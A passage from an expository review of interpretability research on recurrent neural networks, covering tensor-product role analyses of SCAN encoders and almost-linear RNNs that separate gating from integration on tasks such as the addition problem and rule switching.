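Other rules have no such rationale. When the second half is "jump around left", "jump" gets role 17, but when it is "jump around right", "jump" gets role 4, the same as "around". SCAN treats left and right the same way, so nothing in the task calls for this difference. Soulos and colleagues concede that the scheme isn't simple or transparent. They answer that it is meant to describe what the network does, however complicated, and that no person would have hypothesized it.

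### Exchanging one word for another

Substitution replaces the whole vector at once, so it can't show whether each word's part of the vector has its own effect on the output. This matters for the older debate about neural networks and symbols because, as Soulos and colleagues recount, Jerry Fodor and his colleagues insisted that the constituents of a representation can explain compositionality only if each one is itself a cause of behaviour.

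The test they devised, which they call constituent surgery, starts from the GRU's own vector for a command. To exchange one word for another in role $r$, they compute

$$e' = e + W\big((f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}) \otimes r\big)$$

and run the decoder from $e'$. In the small example above, suppose that $f_{\text{thrice}} = (1, 1)$. To turn "jump twice" into "jump thrice", we add

$$(1, -2) \otimes (1, -1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

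to the grid, which then becomes $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$. Unbinding the last word now gives $(1, 1)$, and unbinding the first still gives $(2, 1)$.

Only words of the same grammatical category can be swapped, and Soulos and colleagues did not swap "and" or "after" because these words affect the roles of many others. Their main example starts with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and makes five swaps in a row.

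| Exchange | Role | Output of the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | RTURN RTURN JUMP three times, then LTURN RUN twice |
| run → look | 11 | RTURN RTURN JUMP three times, then LTURN LOOK twice |
| jump → walk | 10 | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then LTURN LOOK twice |
| left → right | 36 | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then RTURN LOOK twice |
| twice → thrice | 8 | RTURN RTURN WALK three times, then RTURN LOOK three times |
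| opposite → around | 17 | RTURN WALK twelve times, then RTURN LOOK three times |

Every output is correct for the edited command. The last exchange is the most impressive, because changing one part of the vector lengthens the first subtask from 9 actions to 24 and leaves the second unchanged.

In the workshop version of their paper, Soulos and colleagues also report accuracy for random series of exchanges, counting a series as correct only if the output is right at every step. With no exchanges, accuracy is the network's own 98.5%, and it stays above 83% however many exchanges they make. The same version includes an edit that goes slightly wrong. It changes "opposite" to "around" in a command, so that the correct output becomes RTURN JUMP twelve times and then LTURN LOOK twice. The actual output has LTURN instead of RTURN at action 21 and lacks the final LOOK. Both errors come late in a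 long sequence, and the verbs and overall plan are right.

The behavioural tests left open whether a network stores "around right" as a single template or as two separate parts. These results indicate separate parts, at least in a network trained on the random split, because an analyst can swap "left" for "right" and "opposite" for "around" one at a time. The separation isn't complete, though. When a swap changes the roles of other words according to the extracted rules, Soulos and colleagues update those words as well. To turn "jump around right" into "jump around left" in the second half of an "after" command, they would have to move "jump" from role 4 to role 17 as well as swap the direction.

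The exchanges are also limited in what they can test. Every edited vector stands for another ordinary SCAN command, and the network trained on about four fifths of those, so most edits move the decoder from one training command to another.

### Whether a close fit means that the network computes with symbols

Soulos and colleagues conclude from the fit that the encoder has learned compositional representations, since ROLE could have failed. In the lecture slides *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP*, McCoy (2025) concludes more generally that very strong approximations of this kind show that neural networks have implicit symbolic structure.

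One reason to doubt this view is that ROLE's LSTM may itself work out the structure credited to the encoder. It processes the whole command before it assigns a role, and LSTMs can solve the random split almost perfectly on their own. With enough freedom in choosing roles, such as a different role for each word in every command, the formula could match all 20,910 vectors exactly and reveal nothing about the encoder. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complicated maps can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a match is informative only if something restricts the map.

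ROLE is restricted in that, once it has chosen the roles, the rest of its formula is a sum and a linear transformation. Soulos and colleagues point out that choosing the roles also takes few roles and rules. SCAN's commands contain 151,688 words in total, so a scheme that treated every word in every context separately could need that many conditions, while theirs has 47. That comparison is too generous, because nobody would propose such a scheme, and counting positions from the left takes only one rule. But the small number of roles does limit ROLE's freedom. With 13 words and 16 roles, there are at most 208 word-role pairs, and sums of no more than nine of them approximate 20,910 vectors well enough for the decoder to succeed 92% of the time. The exchanges also support this, since their roles came from the written rules, without the LSTM.

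Soulos and colleagues also applied ROLE to four networks that encode English sentences and found no evidence that these networks rely on compositional structure. For most of them, a scheme that ignored word order did nearly as well as the learned roles.

A second objection concerns the size of the tensor product. The filler vectors had 100 entries and the role vectors 50, so each outer product had 5,000. In a space that large, $W$ can send each word-role pair to its own vector, unrelated to all the others. The formula would then amount to a lookup table of pairs, in which "jump" in role 8 and "jump" in role 11 needn't have anything in common. Both the substitution scores and the results of the exchanges would be the same. They therefore support only the weaker claim that each pair makes its own additive contribution, not that fillers and roles are separate components.

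A direct test of the stronger claim is to leave some word-role pairs out when fitting the approximation, then check whether it can predict them from the same word in other roles and the same role with other words. Zhang and McCoy report an exploratory experiment of this kind in which the approximation extended to the missing pairs. Their work covers digit sequences of fixed length and English sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object pattern. On the digit sequences, tensor products approximated simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with an average substitution accuracy of 99.97%. Zhang and McCoy chose these domains because the roles are easy to specify in advance, and they leave more variable structures to future work. SCAN has one of these more variable structures, so the result makes shared fillers more plausible there but does not establish them.

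Even an exact formula would only describe how the encoder stores a command. Brenner and Koppe found that a purely linear encoder, whose final state is by construction a sum of contributions from the words, can also solve SCAN, so storing words and roles doesn't require much computation. The formula also doesn't explain how the GRU arrives at its sum while reading from left to right. The word "jump" has role 46 in "jump left" but role 34 in "jump left twice", so the encoder can't settle the role until it has read what follows. It must revise the contribution of an earlier word in later updates, which the analysis of final vectors doesn't cover.

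The decoder is the larger gap in this account because it carries out the command. Soulos and colleagues suggest that it could check for roles 17 and 30 to determine whether the command contains "after" or "and", then look up the words in the other roles to work out each phrase. They say the real process may differ, and they leave the decoder's operations for future work.

A successful edit also leaves open how the decoder works, as Csordás and colleagues' study of GRUs that repeat sequences shows. In the smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, the decoder has to remove the item with the largest magnitude from the sum of stored items before it can read the next, so it cannot look up an arbitrary position directly. Csordás and colleagues could still swap one symbol for another by adding a scaled difference of two vectors, which worked 83% to 87% of the time. In the largest networks, with 1,024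 units, each position has a separate subspace that can be read independently. Replacing the contents of a subspace worked every time in these networks, but the scaled edit, designed for the other mechanism, also worked 94% of the time.

Zhang and McCoy report that tensor products can also describe codes based on magnitude, and that tensor-product approximations of some GRUs and LSTMs reach perfect substitution accuracy even where linear probes can't fully recover the sequence. A good fit on SCAN could therefore come from either a decoder that looks up roles as a symbolic program would or one that works through its memory in a fixed order.

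All of this evidence comes from a network trained on the random split. Soulos and colleagues suggest that the untidy role scheme they found may explain why such networks fail on the systematic splits. They propose that systematic generalisation requires simpler and more compositional roles, and that researchers could use ROLE to check whether networks that generalise better have them.

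## The view that the network switches between simple linear rules

Soulos and colleagues described how the encoder stores a command but left open how the decoder carries it out. The third account starts with how the hidden state changes at each step. In the networks that Brenner and Koppe trained, every step follows a linear rule, and the rule changes only when one of a limited set of units changes sign.

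### Fixed points and slow modes

The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits and then try to work out how they solve their tasks. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed starting with a network's fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged:

$$h^* = f(h^*, x) \quad \text{for a constant input } x.$$

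Near a fixed point, even a complicated update is approximately linear. If nearby states move towards the point, it is stable and can serve as a memory. Near a saddle, states move towards the point along most directions but away from it along one or a few, so two similar states can end up in different places.

Linear behaviour also splits into independent patterns of activity, called modes. Each mode has an eigenvalue, the factor that multiplies the pattern at every step. After 48 steps, the length of SCAN's longest action sequence, less than 1% of a pattern remains if its eigenvalue is 0.9, but about 62% remains if it is 0.99. A network can therefore hold information in a slow mode, which has an eigenvalue near 1. A slow mode can also keep a running total of its inputs, which is called integration.

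Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive on three input lines, and each of three outputs must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own line. To find the fixed points, they took 600 states from the running network and searched from each one for points where the state changes as slowly as possible. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and most of the others were saddles between them. Sussillo and Barak then varied the strength of the pulse that flips one bit. As they raised it from zero, the state came closer to a saddle and finally crossed over to the new memory.

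The method's numerical search can miss fixed points, and its linear description holds only near the points it finds. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, add that fixed points alone don't describe how a network moves from one kind of local behaviour to another.

### Networks made of linear pieces

Both weaknesses disappear if the network is exactly piecewise linear. Durstewitz (2017), in *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, developed such a network to infer the dynamics behind recordings from the rat brain. All its units are ReLUs, so the update is linear as long as no unit crosses its threshold. An analyst can solve one set of linear equations for each combination of active and inactive units and obtain all the fixed points without a search.

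However, the number of combinations doubles with each unit. Durstewitz considered the full check feasible for networks of fewer than about 30 units, which have up to about half a billion combinations. A network of 128 units, the size of Brenner and Koppe's encoder and decoder, would have about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

The almost-linear RNN, or AL-RNN, avoids this by making most units linear. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues introduced it in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) to model a system from measurements with as few linear pieces as possible. It recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions of the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos. Brenner and Koppe later used the same network to study how recurrent networks solve tasks, including SCAN.

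An AL-RNN has $M$ units, of which the last $P$ are ReLU units. Its update is

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W \Phi^*(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + h.$$

- $z_t$ is the hidden state.
- $\Phi^*$ leaves the linear units as they are and replaces negative values of the ReLU units with zero.
- $W$ holds the connection weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ determines how strongly unit $j$ affects unit $i$.
- $A$ is a diagonal matrix that connects each ReLU unit to its own previous value, including when that value is negative. Its entries for the linear units are zero because $W$ already contains their self-connections.
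- $s_t$ is the input and $C$ its weights. In SCAN, $s_t$ marks the current word with a single 1, so $C s_t$ is a learned vector for that word.
- $h$ is a constant vector, the bias.

The only nonlinear part is $\Phi^*$, and how it acts depends only on which of the $P$ ReLU units are positive. The space of hidden states therefore has $2^P$ linear regions, one for each combination. Each region's bitcode has a 1 for every positive unit and a 0 for every other ReLU unit. With four ReLU units there are 16 regions, from 0000 to 1111, however many linear units the network has.

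For a region with bitcode $b$, let $D_b$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every linear unit and every positive ReLU unit, and a 0 for the rest. Inside the region, $\Phi^*(z)$ is just $D_b z$, and the update becomes

$$z_t = F_b z_{t-1} + C s_t + h, \qquad F_b = A + W D_b.$$

The eigenvalues of $F_b$ show which patterns persist, fade or grow there. Without input, the region's fixed point is the solution of $z^* = F_b z^* + h$, which is

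$$z_b^* = (I - F_b)^{-1} h,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The analyst then has to check that $z_b^*$ itself has bitcode $b$. If it lies in another region, the network can't rest there, because a different rule applies at that point.

These formulas also imply that a region contains at most one fixed point if $I - F_b$ has an inverse. An AL-RNN that stored three bits in eight separate stable states, as Sussillo and Barak's network did, would therefore need at least eight regions, and so at least three ReLU units. Tamura and Tanaka prove the general version of this bound.

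### A network with two units

Suppose that unit 1 is linear, unit 2 is a ReLU unit, there is no input, $h = 0$, and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

From the state $(1, 0.4)$, both values pass through $\Phi^*$ unchanged, and the next state is

$$A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} + W \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

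From $(1, -0.4)$, $\Phi^*$ replaces the second value with zero before $W$ acts on it:

$$A \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.4 \end{pmatrix} + W \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -0.08 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices of the two regions are

$$F_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

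Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1 and 0.2, but the regions behave differently because the upper right entries differ. In region 1, unit 2 adds half its value to unit 1 at every step, so unit 1 climbs from 1 towards 1.25. In region 0, unit 2 adds nothing, and unit 1 stays at 1. Unit 1 integrates its input from unit 2, and the sign of unit 2 gates that input by determining whether it reaches unit 1.

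When an eigenvalue is exactly 1, $I - F_b$ has no inverse, and Brenner and Koppe's procedure counts no fixed point for that region. In this example, however, every state of the form $(c, 0)$ is fixed, so the network could store any number $c$. Trained networks usually only come close to this. Brenner and Koppe's linear models of film reviews, for instance, had a single fixed point and one mode that decayed very slowly.

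Neither starting state ever leaves its region, because multiplying unit 2 by 0.2 doesn't change its sign. A small change to the weights makes the network switch by itself. Let the self-connection of unit 1 be 0.9 instead of 1, and let $h = (0.1, 0.04)$. The formula now gives the fixed point $(1.25, 0.05)$ for region 1, which is valid, and $(1, 0.05)$ for region 0, which isn't, because its second value is positive. From $(1, -0.4)$, the network runs as follows:

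| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bitcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 0.0464 | 1 |

The rule for region 0 moves the state towards a point on the other side of the boundary. Once the state has crossed, the other rule applies and unit 1 starts to rise towards 1.25. A lower starting value for unit 2 can delay the crossing, so the starting state can determine when the switch happens. This matters for SCAN because the decoder starts from the encoder's final state and receives no further words, so its switches have to arise from the state itself.

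### How training shapes the result

Brenner and Koppe made two choices in training that affect what an analyst will find. One was to use a linear readout, which scores each possible action with a weighted sum of the units' values. A more powerful readout could do part of the task itself. With a linear readout, the recurrent updates have to produce a state from which weighted sums can give the correct action the highest score. The decoder then picks the action with the highest score, which is a simple nonlinear step.

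The other choice was a penalty that encourages memory. For half of the units, training minimises the task error plus

$$\tau \sum_i \Big[ (\tilde{a}_{ii} - 1)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}^2 + h_i^2 \Big],$$

where $\tilde{a}_{ii}$ is the total self-connection of unit $i$ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The three terms push the self-connection towards 1, the connections from other units towards 0 and the bias towards 0. If a linear unit reached all three targets, its update would be

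$$z_{i,t} = z_{i,t-1} + (C s_t)_i,$$

which is perfect integration. In a SCAN network with 128 units, the penalty covers 64, most of them linear when $P$ is small.

The slow modes that Brenner and Koppe report are therefore partly a result of how they trained the networks. They tried several penalty strengths, including zero, and found that performance depended on the number of ReLU units in much the same way each time. This suggests that the penalty doesn't explain that relationship, but networks trained without it could still store information differently. The penalty also discourages gating like that in the two-unit example, because it penalizes the connection of 0.5 from unit 2 to unit 1. If a trained network has such a connection anyway, the connection presumably helped with the task enough to outweigh the penalty.

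### Whether the method finds only the switches it builds in

A ReLU unit is a switch by design, so any AL-RNN with at least one ReLU unit has regions and a bitcode at every step, even before training. Describing a trained network as switching between linear rules is therefore not informative by itself. It becomes informative if the network depends on the switches, uses few of them, or switches at moments that matter for the task.

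To find out whether a network needs switches, Brenner and Koppe trained networks with different numbers of ReLU units. Without any ReLU units, the encoder and decoder got only 20% to 30% of SCAN's test sequences right. This shows that the task requires some nonlinearity in the recurrent updates. However, switching is the only kind of nonlinearity an AL-RNN has, so the experiment can't show that the task requires switching in particular. A network with smooth nonlinear units might solve SCAN without anything like a switch.

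Better evidence suggests that training favours few switches even when many are available. Brenner and Koppe trained networks to read eight symbols, wait 200 steps and repeat them. With ten ReLU units, these networks had 1,024 regions but spent most of the recall phase in a small number of them. On another task, adding marked numbers, training networks made entirely of ReLU units often moved some units so far from zero that they hardly ever changed sign, although the architecture did not require this.

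The number of switches still depends on the analyst's choice of $P$. Tamura and Tanaka found that networks with more ReLU units visited more regions on the same task, so some of the switches in a larger network are probably redundant. Training often fails when $P$ is close to the minimum, so they started with ten ReLU units, used the fixed points to choose which ones to make linear, and retrained the network. On the three-bit memory task, this produced a minimal network 78% of the time, compared with 29% for direct training with the same final number of ReLU units. If a network still works after a unit is made linear and the network is retrained, the task didn't require that unit's switches. Tamura and Tanaka applied this test to memory tasks and chaotic systems, but not to SCAN.

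Brenner and Koppe's own reply to the objection is that they don't claim ReLU units are the right way to solve these tasks. They chose them because the changes of rule are easy to see. What they expect to find in other networks is the same functional roles: mostly linear memory, interrupted by occasional nonlinear events that gate an input or change the rule. To support this, they replaced the ReLU function with three others. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and hardtanh is a version of tanh made of straight lines. On the task of repeating symbols after a delay, the networks recalled these percentages of symbols:

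| Function | 3 of 50 units nonlinear | All 50 units nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 96 | 38 |
| ReLU | 92 | 39 |
| tanh | 90 | 58 |
| hardtanh | 88 | 46 |

Purely linear networks recalled 58%. Making a few units nonlinear helped a great deal whichever activation function they used, and making all the units nonlinear removed the benefit. The advantage of sparse nonlinearity therefore doesn't depend on ReLU.

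These results are only scores, though. Brenner and Koppe report that the mechanism was less clear with tanh, where a unit can only approximate a switch by moving between the steep and flat parts of its curve. They also left SCAN out of these comparisons.

The strongest evidence against the reply comes from Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. They trained hundreds of networks to judge whichever of two stimuli a cue indicated and ignore the other. In the ReLU networks, the cue inhibited the units that represented the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh networks, it pushed those units onto the flat part of the tanh curve, where further input made no difference. Irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training influenced the choices of the ReLU networks but not those of the tanh networks.

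Both circuits block the irrelevant stimulus, so Brenner and Koppe's claim holds at the level of functional roles. But knowing that role was not enough to predict how the networks would respond to unfamiliar inputs, and SCAN's systematic splits test that kind of behaviour. A mechanism found in an AL-RNN may therefore be a poor predictor of how other recurrent networks generalise.

The gap is wider for the LSTMs and GRUs in the earlier SCAN studies. Their gates can be partly open, so their updates needn't fall into separate linear regions. Brenner and Koppe tested LSTMs and GRUs on some other tasks, but compared only their scores.

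## How gating is separated from integration

It is hard to tell what any one unit contributes when a SCAN command can require 48 actions and each network has 128 units. Brenner and Koppe also trained AL-RNNs on tasks simple enough to follow from start to finish. The easiest task only requires the network to add up evidence. In others, it must also select which inputs to add, or reverse the direction in which they count. Comparing these tasks shows what the ReLU units contribute beyond memory.

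### Integration alone

The easiest task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Brenner and Koppe used 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each cut or padded to 128 words. A small nonlinear network converted each word into an input vector. The AL-RNN processed these vectors one at a time, and a linear readout classified the review from the final hidden state.

Accuracy hardly changed with the number of ReLU units, even when there were none. With ReLU units, the hidden state ended in one of a handful of regions for nearly all reviews. In a negative review, the hidden state moved sharply at words such as "worst" and "terrible" and very little in between.

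A single slow mode held the result. Its eigenvalue was close to 1 and all the others were much smaller, so other patterns of activity soon faded. The direction in which the hidden states varied most accounted for 98% of their variance, and it matched the slow mode almost exactly (their cosine was above 0.999). The network was in effect keeping one running score,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-t} c_t,$$

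where $c_t$ is the contribution of word number $t$ and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The first of 128 words keeps 88% of its weight if $\lambda$ is 0.999, but only 28% if it is 0.99.

In a score like this, "not" can't reverse the word that follows, because each word's contribution is fixed before the network adds it. The flat accuracy suggests that such reversals rarely determine whether a review is positive or negative. The word network also did part of the classification, since it could make "terrible" strongly negative before the AL-RNN received it.

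Recognising handwritten digits is an intermediate case. The network received each image as a sequence of 784 steps, after preprocessing that picked out local strokes. Linear networks already performed well, and adding a moderate number of ReLU units raised accuracy to as much as 98.6%. The network used slow modes for all digits, but different digits ended in different regions, with slightly different eigenvalues. The ReLU units adjusted the integration for each digit, but the network mostly didn't need them.

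### Why no linear network can solve the addition problem

In the addition problem, a network receives a stream of random numbers $x_t$, each with a mark $m_t$ that is 1 for two of the numbers and 0 for the rest. At the end, it must output the sum of the two marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe used sequences of 100 steps and placed both marks in the first half, so the network also had to hold its answer for about 50 steps.

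They proved that no linear recurrent network can solve this problem, however many units it has. Such a network updates its state by

$$z_t = F z_{t-1} + C s_t + h, \qquad s_t = (x_t, m_t),$$

and its answer is a weighted sum of the final state, $y_T = B z_T$. Writing out all $T$ updates gives

$$y_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t x_t + \beta_t m_t) + \gamma.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_t$ equals $B F^{T-t} C_1$, where $C_1$ is the column of $C$ that multiplies the number inputs. $\beta_t$ has the same form, with the column for the marks in place of $C_1$, and $\gamma$ is the total contribution of the bias and the starting state. The coefficient $\alpha_t$ depends on the weights and the position $t$, but not on the marks.

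Step 20 has a mark in some sequences but not in others. When it has a mark, raising $x_{20}$ by 0.1 should raise the answer by 0.1, which requires $\alpha_{20} = 1$. When it has no mark, the same change should not affect the answer, which requires $\alpha_{20} = 0$. No single value meets both requirements. The mark can add a fixed amount to the answer, but it can't change how much the number next to it counts.

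In the experiments, linear networks had a mean squared error of 0.15. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as is usual for this problem, always answering 1 gives an error of about 0.17. The best linear formula adds a small fraction of every number in the first half and has an error of about 0.16. The linear networks had therefore learned almost nothing about which numbers to add.

### A solution built by hand

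One ReLU unit is enough to remove the obstacle. The following solution is an illustration, with weights chosen by hand instead of by training:

$$p_t = x_t + m_t - 1, \qquad \text{total}_{t+1} = \text{total}_t + \max(0, p_t).$$

Since no number is larger than 1, $p_t$ is never positive without a mark, and the maximum turns it into 0. With a mark, the +1 and −1 cancel, so $p_t$ is just $x_t$. Here is the solution at work on four numbers, two of them marked:

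| Step | Number | Mark | $p_t$ | Amount added | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Schmidt, Koppe and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems with multiple time scales and long-range dependencies*, give the same solution as an exact setting of a two-unit network's weights. As an AL-RNN, it has a linear unit for the total and a ReLU unit for $p$. When $p$ is positive or negative, respectively, the matrices that update the state are

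$$F_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

As in the two-unit network of the previous section, the upper left entry preserves the total and the upper right entry is the gate.

A network whose units can multiply can also solve the problem by computing $m_t x_t$, which is exactly the amount to add. The gates of LSTMs and GRUs multiply one signal by another, so these networks could use this method. The average error was 0.0009 for LSTMs and 0.0006 for GRUs, though both errors varied widely between runs.

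### What trained networks do

Brenner and Koppe illustrate the learned solution with a network of two ReLU units. The network stays in one region for almost the whole sequence and briefly enters another at the two marked steps. Between the marked steps, its output rises slowly at a constant rate. Each marked number shifts the output to a higher line with the same slope, and the output reaches the correct sum at step 100.

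The hand-built network has no such drift, but we can add one without changing the answer. If the total gains a constant $d$ at every step, the readout can subtract $100d$ at the end. The learned solution is therefore close to the hand-built one, but the hand-built total stays correct however long the network runs, while a network with a constant drift would overshoot on a longer sequence.

To check whether this separation was general, Brenner and Koppe took their best network at each number of ReLU units and counted how often it occupied each region at marked and unmarked steps. The networks used a few common regions for integration and a few rare ones, which appeared at the marks, for gating. No region served both functions, even with 10 or 50 ReLU units, where integration spread over several neighbouring regions.

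Part of this result follows from the proof. If an AL-RNN passed through the same regions regardless of the marks, it would apply the same linear rules every time and fail for the same reason as a linear network. A successful AL-RNN must therefore switch regions in response to the marks. The proof doesn't imply the clean split found experimentally in the best networks. A network could switch in a much messier way, for example by using the same region to admit a number early in the sequence and to ignore one later.

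The memory penalty also encouraged integration directly. Schmidt and colleagues, who devised it, called the penalised units the "memory" subsystem and the rest the "computational" one. They found that the penalty brought the networks' leading eigenvalues closer to 1 on the addition problem. But the penalty does not depend on the marks, so the networks had to learn when to open the gate.

The table gives the mean squared errors of networks with 50 units for the four activation functions from the previous section. For comparison, linear networks had an error of 0.15.

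| Function | 3 of 50 units nonlinear | All 50 units nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| ReLU | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| tanh | 0.0009 | 0.0036 |
| hardtanh | 0.004 | 0.006 |

With three ReLU units, the typical error is about 0.02 on a sum that averages 1, compared with about 0.4 for a linear network. Squared error falls about 500-fold from zero nonlinear units to three, then roughly doubles from three ReLU units to 50. The results therefore support the need for some gating much more strongly than the advantage of having only a little. For hardtanh, the scores varied so much between runs that the two columns can hardly be told apart.

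The training records further complicate the case for sparse nonlinearity. Networks with one ReLU unit often failed to find any solution, although the hand-built example shows that one is enough. Brenner and Koppe suggest that training is less likely to find the right mechanism when there are fewer nonlinear units. Networks with 10 or 25 ReLU units usually learned, but their error sometimes jumped back up during training. All-ReLU networks learned fastest and included the best single network, though their median result was slightly worse.

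The best fully nonlinear network still confined its gating to a few regions, while the worst ones spread their activity over many. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because errors on the training and test sequences were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.995). Having many ReLU units therefore doesn't prevent a network from separating gating from integration, but training seems to find that separation less reliably.

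### A cue that reverses the evidence

The gate in the addition problem opens for one step at a time, but in context-dependent integration, a cue at the start has to control how the network treats everything that follows. The network receives one of two cues, then 100 positive or negative numbers. It must report the sign of their sum if it received the first cue, and the opposite sign if it received the second.

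Linear networks of every size stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance. In these networks, the cue can add a constant to the final score, but it can't change the sign of the numbers' contribution. A linear network could in principle reach 75% by answering correctly after one cue and always giving the same answer after the other. But the usual classification loss heavily penalises the confident mistakes this would produce, so the network gets a lower loss by ignoring the numbers.

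Networks with one linear unit and one ReLU unit reached up to 96%. In the example Brenner and Koppe analysed, the first cue makes the ReLU unit positive and the second makes it mostly negative. The two cues therefore put the network in different regions, and the linear unit adds up the evidence in opposite directions.

Another hand-built example shows how a sign can do this. Let unit $c$ start at 10 after the first cue and at −10 after the second, and let it add each number $e_t$ as it arrives. Unit $r$ receives twice the positive part of $c$:

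$$c_t = c_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad r_t = 2\max(0, c_{t-1}), \qquad \text{score} = r - c - 10.$$

One step without input at the end lets $r$ catch up with $c$. The final values for numbers that add up to 3 or −3 are then:

| Cue | Sum of the numbers | $c$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 13 | 26 | 3 |
| First | −3 | 7 | 14 | −3 |
| Second | 3 | −7 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | −13 | 0 | 3 |

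When $c$ is positive, the score is $2c - c - 10 = c - 10$, so the evidence counts positively. When $c$ is negative, the score is $-c - 10$, so the same evidence counts negatively. The trained network's weights may differ from these, but the sign of one unit has the same effect in both.

This separation differs from the one in the addition problem in that both regions integrate, but they use the evidence differently. Gating and integration aren't assigned to separate units either, since the trained network's ReLU unit selects the region and also adds up evidence after the first cue.

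Sparse nonlinearity did not improve performance on this task. Networks with 3 nonlinear units out of 50 and networks with all 50 nonlinear both reached about 95% with each of the four activation functions.

### Switching rules in a model of rat recordings

Brenner and Koppe next tried a similar task using neural recordings that Chris Rodgers and Michael DeWeese had made from rats switching between two rules. In the most important trials, a rat heard a low or high warble together with a sound from the left or right. Under the spatial rule, left meant "go" and right meant "don't go". Under the pitch rule, low meant "go" and high meant "don't go". A high warble with a sound on the left therefore required opposite responses under the two rules.

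The data came from the auditory cortex of one rat in a single session, and included 723 trials in which the rat responded correctly. In each trial, the AL-RNN received the rule for a tenth of a second and then, after a one-second delay, the sounds. It had to produce the right decision and reproduce the recorded neurons' activity.

In networks with more than 99% correct decisions, the two rules led to almost completely different regions. For trials with both kinds of sound, Brenner and Koppe recorded which region the network was in when the sounds began. In the successful networks, this region was one occupied under only one of the rules in 97% of trials, compared with 32% in the unsuccessful networks. Across networks, accuracy rose with the degree of separation (r = 0.66).

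Linear networks levelled off at about 87% accuracy. They responded "go" whenever the sound came from the left or the warble was low, regardless of the rule. This strategy works on many trials but fails when the two features conflict.

When Brenner and Koppe trained networks on the decisions alone, linear networks with three units often solved the task perfectly, even though the argument about cues should apply here too. The score for "go" has to be higher for left and high than for right and low under the spatial rule, and lower under the pitch rule. In a linear network the rule adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't reverse their order. The networks answered at the rat's own decision times, which differed between trials, and this timing may have given them extra information. Until the result is explained, these recordings are weaker evidence than the synthetic tasks about when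 nonlinearity is necessary.

The regions also belong to the AL-RNN, not the rat's cortex. The network received the rule as an input and its decision depended on the rule, so it might have separated the rules even if the recorded neurons did not. Brenner and Koppe didn't force a network into the wrong region, so they showed only that separation correlates with accuracy.

### Gating by a modelled brain circuit

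Liu and Wang (2024) did carry out an intervention of this kind in *Flexible gating between subspaces in a neural network model of internally guided task switching*. They trained recurrent networks to match cards by colour or by shape. The rule changed without warning, so each network had to notice an error, infer the new rule and remember it over the following trials.

Their networks have one module that holds the rule and another that selects a card. Each module has 70 excitatory and 30 inhibitory units, and the inhibitory units represent three types of neuron found in the brain. Experimental findings determined which types could connect to each other, and the networks learned the connection strengths during training. After the rule changed, most of the trained networks made one error and then followed the new rule.

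The card-selecting module used different patterns of activity for the two rules. Liu and Wang found that the activity under each rule varied within a subspace, or set of directions, and that the two subspaces were nearly at right angles. The inhibitory units that represent somatostatin neurons helped keep the subspaces apart. Each of these units mainly inhibited the input branches of excitatory units that favoured the other rule.

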